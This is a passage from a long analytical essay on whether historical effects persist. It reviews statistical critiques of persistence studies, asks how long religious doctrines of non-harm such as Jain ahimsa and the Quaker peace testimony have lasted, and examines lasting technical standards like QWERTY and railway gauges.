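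The corrected regression fits a smooth surface over the map to account for broad geographic patterns, so that only the remaining differences count as evidence. It then divides the map into a few large blocks, usually four. Most places in a block are far from the other blocks, so the blocks are nearly independent, and the differences between them give a more reliable standard error. With four blocks, a t statistic must exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

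Of the 30 studies, two remained significant at 5 percent and two more at 10 percent. The two strongest results link the Spanish Inquisition to present-day income and folklore to trust. The table gives p-values for studies described in earlier sections. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real connection.

| Connection tested | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
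| --- | --- | --- |
| Medieval massacres and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Unstable climates and attachment to tradition | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| Plough farming and women's work | under 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Slavery and politics in the American South | 0.013 | 0.20 |
| African slave exports and income | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Kinship and individualism | under 0.001 | 0.28 |
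| Settler mortality and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Slave raids and mistrust | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Urbanisation in 1500 and income | 0.002 | 0.80 |

Each row comes from one leading regression in a study, and the study's other regressions might hold up better. For ploughs, slave exports, mistrust and urbanisation, the corrected regressions also add controls or drop outliers, so the spatial correction may not account for the whole change.

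Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that the effect is absent, because the data may be too weak to measure it. With four blocks, even a real effect three times as large as its standard error would fail the 5 percent test about half the time.

If none of the 30 effects were real, one or two studies should pass at 5 percent and three at 10 percent. Two passed at 5 percent and four at 10 percent, which is no better than chance. But only five of the 30 corrected p-values are above 0.5, when chance alone would put about 15 there. That suggests some of the effects are real, though a preference among journals for striking results could produce the same pattern.

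### The defence

Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of German massacres, replied to Kelly's early papers. In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) questions whether the critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. He grants that researchers often credit the wrong cause and that "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one looks significant) is common. He also co-wrote two of the four studies that later did best in Conley and Kelly's test, one on the massacres and one on the Inquisition.

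Voth has more confidence in studies that compare a trait, such as antisemitism, with the same trait at an earlier date, because they give researchers less room to try combinations of variables. He doubts a study that uses technology in 1000 BC to predict incomes today, since that technology is a poor predictor of incomes and technology in the centuries between. Conley and Kelly's results support his doubt, because the study's p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.83 when they added simple regional controls.

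Comparing places across a sharp local boundary also gives some protection against accidental correlations. Two variables that change gradually across a map can match by accident, but that match should not produce a jump at an old administrative border. This makes Dell's comparison across the mita boundary more credible than a comparison of whole countries. The German study has similar protection because it also compared towns about 20 miles apart. But a single boundary passes through only a few distinct areas. Conley and Kelly's corrected p-value for the mita is 0.19 with three blocks and 0.06 with five.

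Migration provides another check. Voth cites work by Putterman and Weil on the link between a country's income and how long its territory has had states and farming. The link becomes much stronger when the history of the people's ancestors is used instead of the territory's. These histories differ greatly in the Americas, where about 97 percent of the population descends from people who lived elsewhere. If the link were an accident of geography, accounting for migration should weaken it. However, accidents of geography can also affect the ancestors' homelands, and a thousand migrants from Italy and Spain do not supply a thousand independent histories.

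Agreement between research designs is the strongest evidence when the designs don't rely on the same geographic variation. For example, two independent tests that each give a p-value of 0.10 have a combined p-value of about 0.06. The culture of honour has this kind of independent support, because the experiments with insulted students in Michigan don't depend on where southern counties are.

Even a real spatial pattern can have a different cause from the one a study proposes. Voth discusses Kaliningrad, the formerly German city of Königsberg, where the rates of self-employment in different industries were similar in 1925 and 2010, although the Soviet Union had replaced almost the whole population between those dates. The researchers who found the pattern suggested that the new residents learned of the area's potential for small business and passed that knowledge on. Voth thinks surviving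 factories and infrastructure are a more likely explanation.

East Germans who grew up under Communism favoured redistribution more than West Germans did. This attitude may have lasted, but the Communist regime did not create it. Before 1945, the region already had more Communist voters, more working women and lower church attendance than the west.

Voth has since helped to make spatial checks easier to run. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) provide software that detects and corrects an extreme form of spatial autocorrelation, using a method by the econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson. They acknowledge that such autocorrelation can produce spurious results, but they do not re-run the disputed studies.

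### What an effect of 0.11 means

Spatial checks test whether an effect exists. In *Persistence* (2023), Jaime Sevilla also tried to estimate how large such effects are by re-analysing seven papers: those on African slave exports and income, slave raids and mistrust, ploughs, the medieval Church, German massacres and Indian ports, and one on self-governing medieval Italian cities. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical variable went with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. The average was 0.11 for the estimates meant to isolate a causal effect.

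Suppose trust scores across ethnic groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. An effect of 0.11 means that a group whose losses to slave raids were one standard deviation above average scores 1.1 points lower today than a group with average losses. The more heavily raided of two groups that differed by this much would be the less trusting one about 53 percent of the time.

The share of the original change that has survived depends on how much the raids lowered trust at the time, which nobody measured, so an effect of 0.11 standard deviations doesn't mean that 11 percent has survived. All of the change has survived if the raids lowered trust by 1.1 points, a fifth if by 5.5 points, and a tenth if by 11 points. The spread between groups can also change. If every difference in trust halved, the effect would be half as large in points but still 0.11 standard deviations.

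The average pools five causal estimates, weighted by their precision, but two of them carry about 99 percent of the weight. These are Nunn and Wantchekon's result on mistrust and Sevilla's own finding that Italian cities with a history of self-government were more likely to win a gold medal for resisting the fascist regime in 1943–45. Sevilla calls himself "cautiously optimistic but not convinced" about that finding.

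Kelly objected that the result on mistrust disappears without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. Sevilla at first treated these respondents as outliers, but corrected himself after a colleague questioned whether it was fair to leave them out. They make up about a quarter of the sample, and Nigeria is Africa's most populous country. Sevilla was right to correct this, because a study of slave raids should not exclude some of the places that suffered most from them. But the three countries lie close together on one coast, so something else about that region could explain its low trust.

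### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish significant results, which inflates the effects that readers see. If the true effect and the standard error are both 0.1, an estimate must be at least about 0.2 to be significant. Every significant estimate in the expected direction will then be at least about double the true effect.

Sevilla used similar research to guess the true size of each effect. If his guesses are right, a study like Nunn's on slave exports would overstate the effect about threefold on average, and one like the plough study about ninefold.

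He also calculated how many analyses a researcher would need to have tried, reporting only the best, for the result to lose its significance. The number was two for the plough study, seven for the German massacres and eight for slave exports, and a researcher could plausibly have tried that many. It was 57 million for slave raids and mistrust, and 648 million for the medieval Church, so selective reporting can't explain those two results.

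Yet of these five studies, the same two have the highest p-values after Conley and Kelly's correction, although the two reviews did not always test the same regression. Sevilla's calculation accepts the reported standard errors, which the spatial critics dispute. He checked the Church study for leftover resemblance between neighbours and found none, but that check can miss a broad trend shared by the historical variable and the modern outcome, such as a difference between western Europe and the rest of the world.

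### Influences that everyone shares

These methods can also miss large, real effects. *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, defines persistence partly by its ability to "explain spatial variation". If a creed made people in every province 20 points more concerned about animals, a comparison of provinces would show no effect.

A reader of Sevilla's review pointed out that early Christianity shaped the ancestors of Britons, Swedes and Spaniards alike, so comparing parts of Europe would reveal little of its influence. Sevilla agreed, but added that if ideas spread until neighbouring groups resemble each other, improving one group's values will not leave it permanently different. A reformer would need to reach a very large population, or have strong reason to think that the change would survive contact with other groups.

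### Fading, holding or growing

A study that links one past event to one modern outcome cannot show what happened in between. Suppose an effect measures 0.1 today, 20 generations after the event. If it began at 1 and has faded steadily, each generation has kept about 89 percent of it, and 0.01 will be left after another 20 generations. If it began at 0.1, it has not faded. If it began at 0.05 and has grown steadily, it will reach 0.2 over the same period. The half-life of about 200 years for antisemitism in German towns also assumes a constant rate of fading, which data from two dates cannot confirm.

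Sevilla found no obvious relation between the size of an effect and the time it had lasted, but seven studies of such different subjects would be very unlikely to reveal one. In the Italian data, medieval self-government predicted resistance medals in the 1940s but did not reliably predict civic behaviour in the 2000s. The effect may have faded, or the two measures may capture different things.

Studies that measure outcomes at more dates show that effects can appear late or change direction. *Time-varying persistence*, another Broadstreet post, describes research on Greek areas where German troops massacred civilians in the Second World War. During the Greek debt crisis, when many Greeks blamed Germany for austerity, sales of German cars fell more in those areas than elsewhere. Car sales before the crisis showed no sign of lingering hostility. In Austria, towns that Ottoman armies had pillaged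 in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. Voth reports that they became more right-wing than other towns after the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning in 2005 against Turkey joining the European Union.

To explain the weak link between medieval massacres and the riots of 1819, the German study likewise suggested that antisemitism surfaces only in the right conditions, but Sevilla was unpersuaded. The Greek study makes a stronger case for dormant hostility because it used press coverage as a separate measure of political tension, and hostility rose with tension.

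In Ukraine, the effect of Stalin's famine on attitudes to Moscow changed direction over time. Communities that had suffered most in the famine were the most opposed to Moscow early in the Second World War and again around the Soviet collapse. Between 1946 and 1958, and again in more recent years, they were less anti-Russian than others. *Time-varying persistence* attributes the reversals to fear of punishment, which led people to hide their resentment except when Moscow was weak.

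## Case histories and surveys: religious doctrines of non-harm

The founders of several religions told their followers not to harm other beings, and some founders included every creature that can feel. These teachings are the closest historical match to an attempt to protect all sentient beings. The rules survive in writing, so researchers can compare what the founders asked for with what followers do now. But these comparisons can't isolate causes, and surveys cover only the religions that lasted.

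### Jain non-violence

Jainism began in India at least 2,500 years ago. Its central rule is ahimsa, or non-violence. In the Acaranga Sutra, one of the oldest Jain scriptures, the rule covers all living things, including plants and the tiny beings that Jains believed lived in earth, water, fire and air.

Nobody could farm or cook under a strict rule of non-harm, so Jains have two versions of it. Monks and nuns take "great vows". They sweep insects out of their way, do not cook, and accept only food that householders have made for themselves. Lay Jains take lesser vows, which forbid them to kill animals deliberately but allow them to harvest and cook plants. The stricter version therefore depends on other people, who do not follow it, to grow and cook the food.

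Lay Jains still mostly follow the lay rule. The figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021), which is based on interviews with almost 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020.

| Group | Call themselves vegetarian | Avoid root vegetables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jains | 92% | 67% |
| Sikhs | 59% | 18% |
| Hindus | 44% | 21% |
| Buddhists | 25% | not given |

Root vegetables matter to Jains because pulling one up kills the whole plant.

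Pew interviewed only 109 Jains (Starr 2021, *6 facts about Jains in India*), so chance alone could move the 92 percent figure by about 5 points either way. Respondents also decided for themselves what "vegetarian" meant. In India's national family health survey, 14.7 percent of Jain men and 4.3 percent of Jain women eat fish, chicken or meat, according to ThePrint's *Nearly 15% Jain men, over 4% Jain women eat non-veg*. If men and women are equally numerous, about 90 percent of Jains eat none of these, which is close to Pew's figure.

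The same survey had put Jain men at only 3.5 percent in 2015–16. A fourfold rise within a few years would be remarkable after 25 centuries, but national samples include so few Jains that chance may account for some of the increase.

Jains keep themselves apart in ways that help the rule last. Pew Research Center's *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets* reports that 85 percent of Jains think a person who eats beef cannot be a Jain. Among Jain vegetarians, 84 percent would not eat in the home of a friend or neighbour who eats meat. About four-fifths of Jains want to stop other Jains from marrying outside the religion, and 72 percent say that all or most of their close friends are Jains. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, a Jain child who doesn't copy a parent will probably copy another Jain.

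These boundaries also make the 92 percent a poor measure of how well families pass the rule on. Suppose 20 of every 100 Jain children take up meat and marry out, and their children grow up as Hindus. A survey of the remaining Jains would find that everyone was vegetarian, even though a fifth of that generation had given up the rule.

Jains are only 0.4 percent of India's population and Hindus are 81 percent, and vegetarian Hindus outnumber vegetarian Jains by almost 100 to 1. Hindus have their own tradition of ahimsa, and it is hard to tell how much they owe to the Jain example. Mohandas Gandhi, who grew up among Jains in Gujarat, is a well-known case of Jain influence. But 71 percent of Hindus in northern India are vegetarian, compared with 57 percent in the west, where Jains are concentrated, and 18 percent in the east, where Jainism began. This pattern gives little reason to think that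 Jains were the main cause of Hindu vegetarianism, though comparing regions would miss any influence that all of India shared.

Ahimsa also differs from the goal of reducing suffering. Jains avoid killing in the hope of escaping the cycle of rebirth, so the doctrine is mainly about one's own conduct. Jains do run animal shelters, but someone could obey every vow and do nothing about the harm that other people cause.

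### Buddhist monks and meat

Buddhism arose in the same part of India at about the same time but had a looser rule. Its first precept is to abstain from killing living beings. But monks begged for their food, and the early monastic code let them eat meat if they had not seen, heard or suspected that someone had killed the animal for them. In the same code, the monk Devadatta asks the Buddha to ban meat altogether, and the Buddha refuses. Many clergy in Tibet, Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia still eat meat under this exemption, according to South China Morning Post's *How Chinese Buddhist monks and nuns became vegetarians*. Their practice follows the founder's rule as the code records it.

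Later Buddhists made the rule stricter. Some scriptures of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that became dominant in East Asia, reject the exemption on the grounds that eating meat destroys compassion, that any animal may have been one's parent in an earlier life, and that all sentient beings can become Buddhas.

Emperor Wu of Liang, who ruled southern China from 502 to 549, turned this argument into law. Monks were already mostly vegetarian, but some ate meat when they were ill. In 522 or 523 (the South China Morning Post gives 520), the emperor banned meat completely and threatened to expel offenders from the clergy. Experts in monastic law objected that their code allowed it. The emperor asked one of them, Sengbian, who the butcher in the market kills for. Sengbian conceded that the butcher kills for the buyer but said that the buyer thinks of the meat as already dead. When the emperor pressed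 him about his own diet, Sengbian admitted that he had eaten meat in middle age and that the meat had not met the standard.

Compassion was probably not the emperor's only motive. *Emperor Wu of Liang's Reinterpretation and Elevation of the Precepts* presents the ban as part of his attempt to unite religious and political authority in himself. His dynasty ended in 557, eight years after his death, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wudi*. Yet Chinese Buddhists still expect monks and nuns to be vegetarian, almost 1,500 years later.

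The ban on meat probably outlasted the dynasty because monasteries took over enforcing it. Chinese monks came to rely more on their own kitchens than on begging, so they could no longer excuse eating meat by saying they had to accept whatever people gave them, and a monk who wanted meat had to break the rule in front of the others.

The ban had much less effect on what other people ate. Many lay Buddhists in China avoid meat on certain days, but most eat it the rest of the time, and the country now raises about half of the world's pigs. The share of Indian Buddhists who are vegetarian, 25 percent, is weak evidence of how long the old teaching lasted, because most Indian Buddhists are Dalits, members of the lowest castes, whose families converted in or after 1956.

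### Protection by decree

Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE, took up Buddhism after a bloody war of conquest. In edicts carved on rocks and pillars, he announced that his kitchens, which had once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day, now killed only two peacocks and a deer. He later forbade people to kill any of a long list of species or to burn forests without good reason.

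Ashoka's empire collapsed in about 185 BCE, less than 50 years after his death, and no surviving record shows a later government enforcing his edicts. The inscriptions survived, but people eventually forgot how to read the script, until James Prinsep, a British official, deciphered it in 1837. Ashoka's reputation had more influence than his law. Buddhist legend made him the model of a righteous king, and Emperor Wu, who lived more than 700 years later, hoped to surpass him.

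Japan's restrictions lasted far longer. In 675 Emperor Tenmu banned the eating of cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens from April to September. Tenmu sponsored Buddhism, but farmers also most needed their draught animals in those months, and the ban left out deer and wild boar. Eating mammals gradually became disreputable, although some people always ate game and nearly everyone ate fish. In the 1680s the shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi began issuing edicts to protect dogs, birds, fish and even insects. He died in 1709, and his successor soon repealed most of them.

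The older taboo ended after 1868, when the new Meiji government began modernising Japan along Western lines. In 1872 the public learned that the emperor had begun eating beef, and the government told Buddhist clergy they could eat meat and marry. Many Japanese priests now do both. In 2022 Japan slaughtered about 839 million animals for meat, or nearly seven per person. An observer in 1850 would have seen twelve centuries of restraint as strong evidence that the taboo would last. Some of that restraint was probably due to poverty, since meat was scarce, and that part would have weakened as people grew richer, whatever the government did.

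### A precept that stopped covering everyone

The first precept also forbids killing people, and Buddhists in Theravada countries have not repealed it. In Myanmar, monks of the 969 movement campaigned against Muslims, and Buddhist mobs killed dozens of people in Meiktila in 2013. In Sri Lanka, a leader of the monk-led group Bodu Bala Sena addressed a rally shortly before anti-Muslim riots in 2014. Nationalist monks generally present such campaigns as a defence of Buddhism.

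In the Mahavamsa, a Sri Lankan chronicle from about the fifth century, a king regrets the huge number of people who died in his war. Holy monks comfort him by saying that he has killed only one and a half human beings, because two of the dead had taken up Buddhism, one more fully than the other. They say the rest were unbelievers and no better than beasts. The monks kept the rule against killing but narrowed whom it protected. A protection written for artificial minds could fail in the same way if a later generation kept the text but decided that those minds do not really feel.

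### Christians and war

Tertullian and Origen, Christian writers of the second and third centuries, held that Christians should not fight. Some Christians were already serving in the Roman army by the 170s, so this view was never universal. It became much harder to maintain after the emperor Constantine began to favour the Church in the early fourth century, which gave church leaders a stake in the empire's defence. In 314 a council at Arles threatened to exclude soldiers who threw down their weapons in peacetime, and about a century later Augustine explained when a war could be just.

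Bishops continued to forbid the clergy to fight. A rule that some early writers had applied to every Christian thus came to bind only a special class, much as full vegetarianism did in China. Church leaders could enforce demanding rules on ordinary members when they wanted to, as they did with the ban on marriage between cousins.

The Quakers, a Protestant group that formed in seventeenth-century England, revived the refusal to fight. In 1660 George Fox and other Quakers declared that they rejected "all wars and strife", and British Quakers kept this peace testimony as official doctrine through the next two centuries. But it was seldom severely tested, because Britain had no general conscription until 1916. From 1757 men could be chosen by ballot for the militia, but they could hire a substitute or pay a £10 fine instead. Most Quakers avoided service in one of these ways, although their national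 assembly complained that hiring substitutes was inconsistent with the testimony.

The First World War severely tested Quaker pacifism. *A Body Divided* (Kennedy 2016) reports that about a third of British Quaker men of military age enlisted, nearly a thousand in all. The Quakers' own survey found that 34 percent of 1,666 members had enlisted. A later count of the returns, which included men who attended meetings without being members, found 731 servicemen among 2,410 men, or 30 percent. The returns were incomplete, and seven regional meetings never sent any, so the total is less certain than the proportion.

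Quakers were still far more likely than other men to refuse to fight. In the official survey, 40 percent of the men had won exemption as conscientious objectors. Kennedy reports that 145 Quakers went to prison because they refused even civilian work as an alternative to fighting, alongside more than a thousand others, mostly socialists. Quakers were roughly one in eight of these prisoners but about one in 2,000 of the population. After more than 250 years, the doctrine still strongly affected its followers' behaviour, though a third of the young men ignored it.

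Most of them faced little penalty within the Society for enlisting. *A matter of conscience*, published by Quakers in Britain, explains that the Society respected individual conscience and so did not disown young men for joining up. In 1915 about a tenth of all members signed a friendly letter to those who had enlisted. One regional meeting did expel Walter Trevelyan Thomson, who had recruited others for the army, but a higher body overturned the decision. Thomson had defended himself by citing Fox's advice that each person should determine God's will for himself. The founders had taught both peace and obedience to an inner light, but had not settled which should prevail if the two conflicted.

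When Parliament introduced conscription, its Quaker members also secured an amendment that offered exemption to all "genuine" conscientious objectors, whatever their religion. Local tribunals applied it grudgingly, but many non-Quakers benefited.

### Adventists and the health message

The Seventh-day Adventist Church is much younger. Ellen White, who helped found it in the United States, reported a vision in June 1863 about diet, alcohol and tobacco, and her later visions moved the church towards vegetarianism. The reason for the diet is care for the human body, which Adventists regard as a temple of the Holy Spirit, and animals benefit only as a side effect.

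*Health Beliefs, Behavior, Spiritual Growth, and Salvation in a Global Population* (McBride, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017–2018 survey of 63,756 Adventists. The results allow a comparison between enforced rules and recommendations, because the church forbids alcohol and tobacco on pain of expulsion but only recommends giving up meat.

| Practice | Church's position | Share who comply |
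| --- | --- | --- |
| No tobacco | Condition of membership | 97% |
| No alcohol | Condition of membership | 91% |
| Vegetarian or vegan diet | Strong recommendation | about 19% |

The table overstates the effect of enforcement. More than half of the world's adults don't drink and about four-fifths don't use tobacco, so most members would comply without any rule. Members who drank may also have left or been expelled before the survey. Adventist News reports that more than four in ten members leave the church. The survey mostly reached people at church services, who are more committed than the average member, so the true share of vegetarians is probably below 19 percent. A founder's recommendation seems to have lost most of its influence on the wider membership within about 150 years.

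The church's growth abroad may explain part of this. Only about 8 percent of members now live in the United States, where the church began. Suppose a church has 100 members, half of them vegetarian, and then gains 100 converts, of whom 10 percent are vegetarian. The share of vegetarians falls from 50 percent to 30 percent, even though nobody has gone back to eating meat.

Christianity Today (2021) reported that members' answers about the health message differed drastically between North America and other parts of the world, and that the researchers wondered whether this was because the churches abroad are younger. If newer churches just need more time, vegetarianism should become more common in them as they age. But diet also depends on factors outside the church, such as income and the food available in shops. *Support of the Health Message and Health Practices in a Global Sample*, by McBride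 and Baltazar, describes a second survey from 2022 and 2023 that asked about diet again, which makes it possible to start testing whether vegetarianism is becoming more common in the newer churches.

### What lasted, and for whom

In every one of these cases the words survive. The table shows what else did.

| Doctrine | Clergy or most committed members | Ordinary members | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
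| Jain non-violence | Very strict practice | About nine in ten avoid meat | Some influence on Hindus, of unknown size |
| Chinese Buddhist ban on meat | Still the norm after almost 1,500 years | Most eat meat | Little visible effect |
| Japanese restrictions on meat | No legal duty since 1872 | Practice abandoned | Not applicable |
| Ashoka's edicts | No clergy to enforce them | Protection lapsed | Example for later rulers |
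| Early Christian refusal to fight | Clergy still barred from combat for centuries | Practice abandoned by most | Revived by Quakers and others |
| Quaker peace testimony | Prison for 145 men in 1916–19 | A third of eligible men enlisted | Legal exemption for objectors |
| Adventist vegetarianism | Promoted by church leaders | About one in five | Some influence on diets elsewhere |

The demanding version of a rule has usually lasted best in a small class of people who build their lives around it. A monk who breaks his vows loses his livelihood and companions, while a lay follower can break the rule and remain a member. Such a class can also preserve a rule for later generations to take up again. But if monks and nuns are 1 percent of a population and everyone else eats as before, their abstinence from meat spares at most about 1 percent of the animals.

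Strict membership is the best-supported explanation for high adherence among ordinary members. Jains have firm boundaries and high adherence, while Quakers tolerated soldiers among their members and had many. But strict membership doesn't guarantee that a religion will survive. Manichaeism, which began in third-century Persia, had a structure much like the Jain one, with an "elect" who ate no meat and would not even harvest plants, and ordinary "hearers" who fed them. It spread from the Roman Empire to China, and a Central Asian state backed it for a time, but persecution helped to destroy it and it has been essentially extinct for centuries. The Cathars of medieval France, whose leading members refused meat and killing, disappeared after a crusade and an inquisition. In India, the Ajivikas, ascetic rivals of the early Jains and Buddhists, also died out. Nobody has a full list of such movements,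 so we can't calculate the odds that a new doctrine of non-harm will last as long as Jainism has.

State support produced the fastest changes, both toward non-harm and away from it. Ashoka and Tsunayoshi protected animals across whole countries within a few years, but Ashoka's protections ended with his dynasty and Tsunayoshi's ended when he died. Constantine's support brought the Church millions of members, but it also meant the Church had to justify the army's violence. Emperor Wu's ban on meat outlasted his support because the monasteries had their own reasons to keep it. A founder with a government's help would therefore do well to use that time to create an enforcer that can continue without it.

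Later interpreters can make a doctrine of non-harm stricter or looser. Mahayana writers extended the protection of animals well beyond what the Buddha had required, while the monks in the Mahavamsa excused a massacre. The outcome depended on what the interpreters wanted, and a founder can't choose who will interpret the doctrine later.

### Strictness and spread

A strict rule changes each member's behaviour more but deters people from joining, so the total effect on members depends on both. India had about 4.5 million Jains at its 2011 census, and if 92 percent were vegetarian, that makes 4.1 million people. The Adventist church had about 21 million members in 2020, and if 19 percent were vegetarian, that makes 4.0 million. A strict doctrine that is at least 2,500 years old and a mild recommendation from the 1860s have produced about the same number of vegetarians. The Adventist figure is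 probably too high, for the reasons given above, but the order of magnitude should be right.

The mild version has been growing faster. The world had one Adventist for every 519 people in 2000 and one for every 350 at the end of 2023. Because the world's population also grew, membership roughly doubled. It is less clear that Adventist vegetarianism will last. Adventists accept the diet partly because they believe science supports it, and if nutritionists concluded that some kind of meat was just as healthy, the church would have little reason to object to it. Jains would still object because their reason for avoiding meat is that it harms animals. Advocates who use arguments about human health to win support for protecting animals take a similar risk, because they may lose that support if the arguments fail.

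Counting the members who comply also misses any influence on people who never join. Researchers at Loma Linda University, an Adventist institution, trace the church's influence on the rise of vegetarianism outside it. Adventists have a reason to rate that influence highly, but their hospitals and schools do serve many non-members, and medical studies of Adventists' health have reached a wide audience.

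Quakers got around the trade-off more directly. They had enough votes and allies in Parliament to get a conscience clause written into law, exempting objectors from military service, though they were too few to keep Britain out of a war and couldn't keep all their own sons out of the army. This worked because they asked the state only to excuse people who objected, so it lost few soldiers. Jains have never had the numbers to stop other Indians from eating meat, and a law against it would impose far more on outsiders than the conscience clause did.

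## Market and engineering records: technology standards

Unlike a religious rule, which people must teach and enforce, a technical standard can last without anyone believing in it. Most people type on a QWERTY keyboard because it came with the machine. Economists have argued about this keyboard since the 1980s. The argument mixes the claim that an early standard lasted with the claim that it lasted despite being worse than an available rival, and the two claims need different evidence.

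### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made both claims. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars couldn't jam this way. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the technical reason for it was disappearing.

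David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Typists first learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave learners a reason to learn QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, much as each draw from the urn makes the same colour more likely. Typists found it hard to unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

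David's claim that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system" is disputed, though QWERTY's persistence is not. As evidence, he cited a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. In United States Navy experiments, typists who switched to it seemed to gain so much speed that the retraining would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded instead that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They restated their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes the main tests:

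| Test | Typists | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Speed rose 75% on Dvorak and 28% on QWERTY | The two groups' scores were not comparable |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak, 10 on QWERTY | Dvorak group needed over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly | Tested experienced typists, not beginners |
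| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours | No QWERTY group |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours | No QWERTY group |

The Navy test is the least reliable of the four. Its report compared the Dvorak typists' first and last scores, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so the group's true gain was probably above 50 percent. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself.

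The 1956 test had better controls, although Dvorak's supporters say it was biased in the other direction. It examined whether employers should retrain their existing typists. Beginners have no old habits to unlearn, so the test is a poor guide to which layout a society should have chosen at the outset.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found the Dvorak keyboard 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis call this no clear advantage. Kay replies that in an ordinary competitive market, a product that is even a few percent better should win unless something blocks it.

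Dvorak could be slightly better than QWERTY and still not be worth switching to. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that users will stay with an old technology unless the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. As a rough calculation, suppose retraining takes 100 hours and Dvorak is 5 percent faster. Each hour on the new keyboard then saves three minutes, so the typist breaks even after 2,000 hours, or two years at four hours a day. An employer whose typists often leave within two years would be right not to pay for the retraining.

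Computer users can now change the keyboard layout with a few clicks, but hardly any do. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer, but lock-in would have the same effect, because someone who learns Dvorak still finds QWERTY on every computer they borrow. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites Hossain and Morgan's platform experiments in support of Liebowitz and Margolis, but those experiments provide no evidence about how good either keyboard is.

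Liebowitz and Margolis make a stronger case about the early competition. In 1889 a typist on the Caligraph, a machine with a different layout, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes, and his colleague typed 129 words a minute blindfolded. QWERTY therefore had capable rivals. But if the layouts were about equally good, a small accidental lead could easily have decided the winner, and little would have been lost. QWERTY is therefore a good example of a lasting standard, but it does little to show that such standards can be harmful mistakes.

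QWERTY has also outlasted the reasons for its design, which have not mattered for a century. Kay finds that the layout was about as good an answer to jamming as its designers could have produced in 1873. He also calculates that the seven different letters in "typewriter" had only about one chance in 5,000 of all landing in the top row by accident. This supports the story that Remington wanted salesmen to be able to type the word quickly, though the odds are less impressive if other words would have seemed equally striking.

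### How Stephenson's gauge spread

QWERTY is a single case, so it can't show how often a different start would have led to a different result. Railways are more informative because many regions separately chose a gauge (the distance between the rails).

In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) traces the most common railway gauge to the engineer George Stephenson. Stephenson had worked on mining railways near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8 inches apart. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he kept that gauge and added half an inch to give the wheels more room. He gave no particular thought to which width was best. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, much of the world would probably have wider track today.

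Builders of new lines copied the gauge so that they could exchange traffic with the first line, and Stephenson's pupils and admirers took it to regions that had no railways yet. Most railway engineers now think a somewhat broader gauge would be slightly better.

Others tried to improve on Stephenson's gauge. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway at 7 feet, expecting it to need little contact with other lines. It needed more than he expected, and the company finished converting to Stephenson's gauge in 1892. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden gave up their own broad gauges in the 1850s, while their networks were small. Spain and Russia had little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown large, and they still have broad gauges. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's network.

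In North America, the first railway in a region usually took whatever gauge its engineer knew, and later lines matched it. Ohio's 4-foot-10-inch gauge began when a company bought a surplus locomotive from New Jersey, reportedly because of its novel whistle, and built track to fit. Puffert simulated this process on a grid and found that the map of gauges depended on which lines came first and what their builders happened to prefer. The founders of a region's first railway had great influence over the region's gauge, but few of them could have known it.

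By the 1860s North America had nine gauge regions. According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, a train in 1865 could reach, on average, 18 percent of the network without a change of gauge. That share rose to 42 percent in 1870 and 90 percent in 1890, as demand for long-distance transport grew and companies merged or began to cooperate. In 1866, for instance, two railways paid a Canadian line between them to lay a third rail so that their trains could pass through.

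Of the six gauges in wide use, only Stephenson's survived beyond a few relic lines. It has lasted almost 200 years, and it began with a larger share of the track than any other. Most regional founders' choices were gone within about 60 years, so judging by Stephenson's gauge alone would overstate how long such choices usually last.

### Thirty-six hours in 1886

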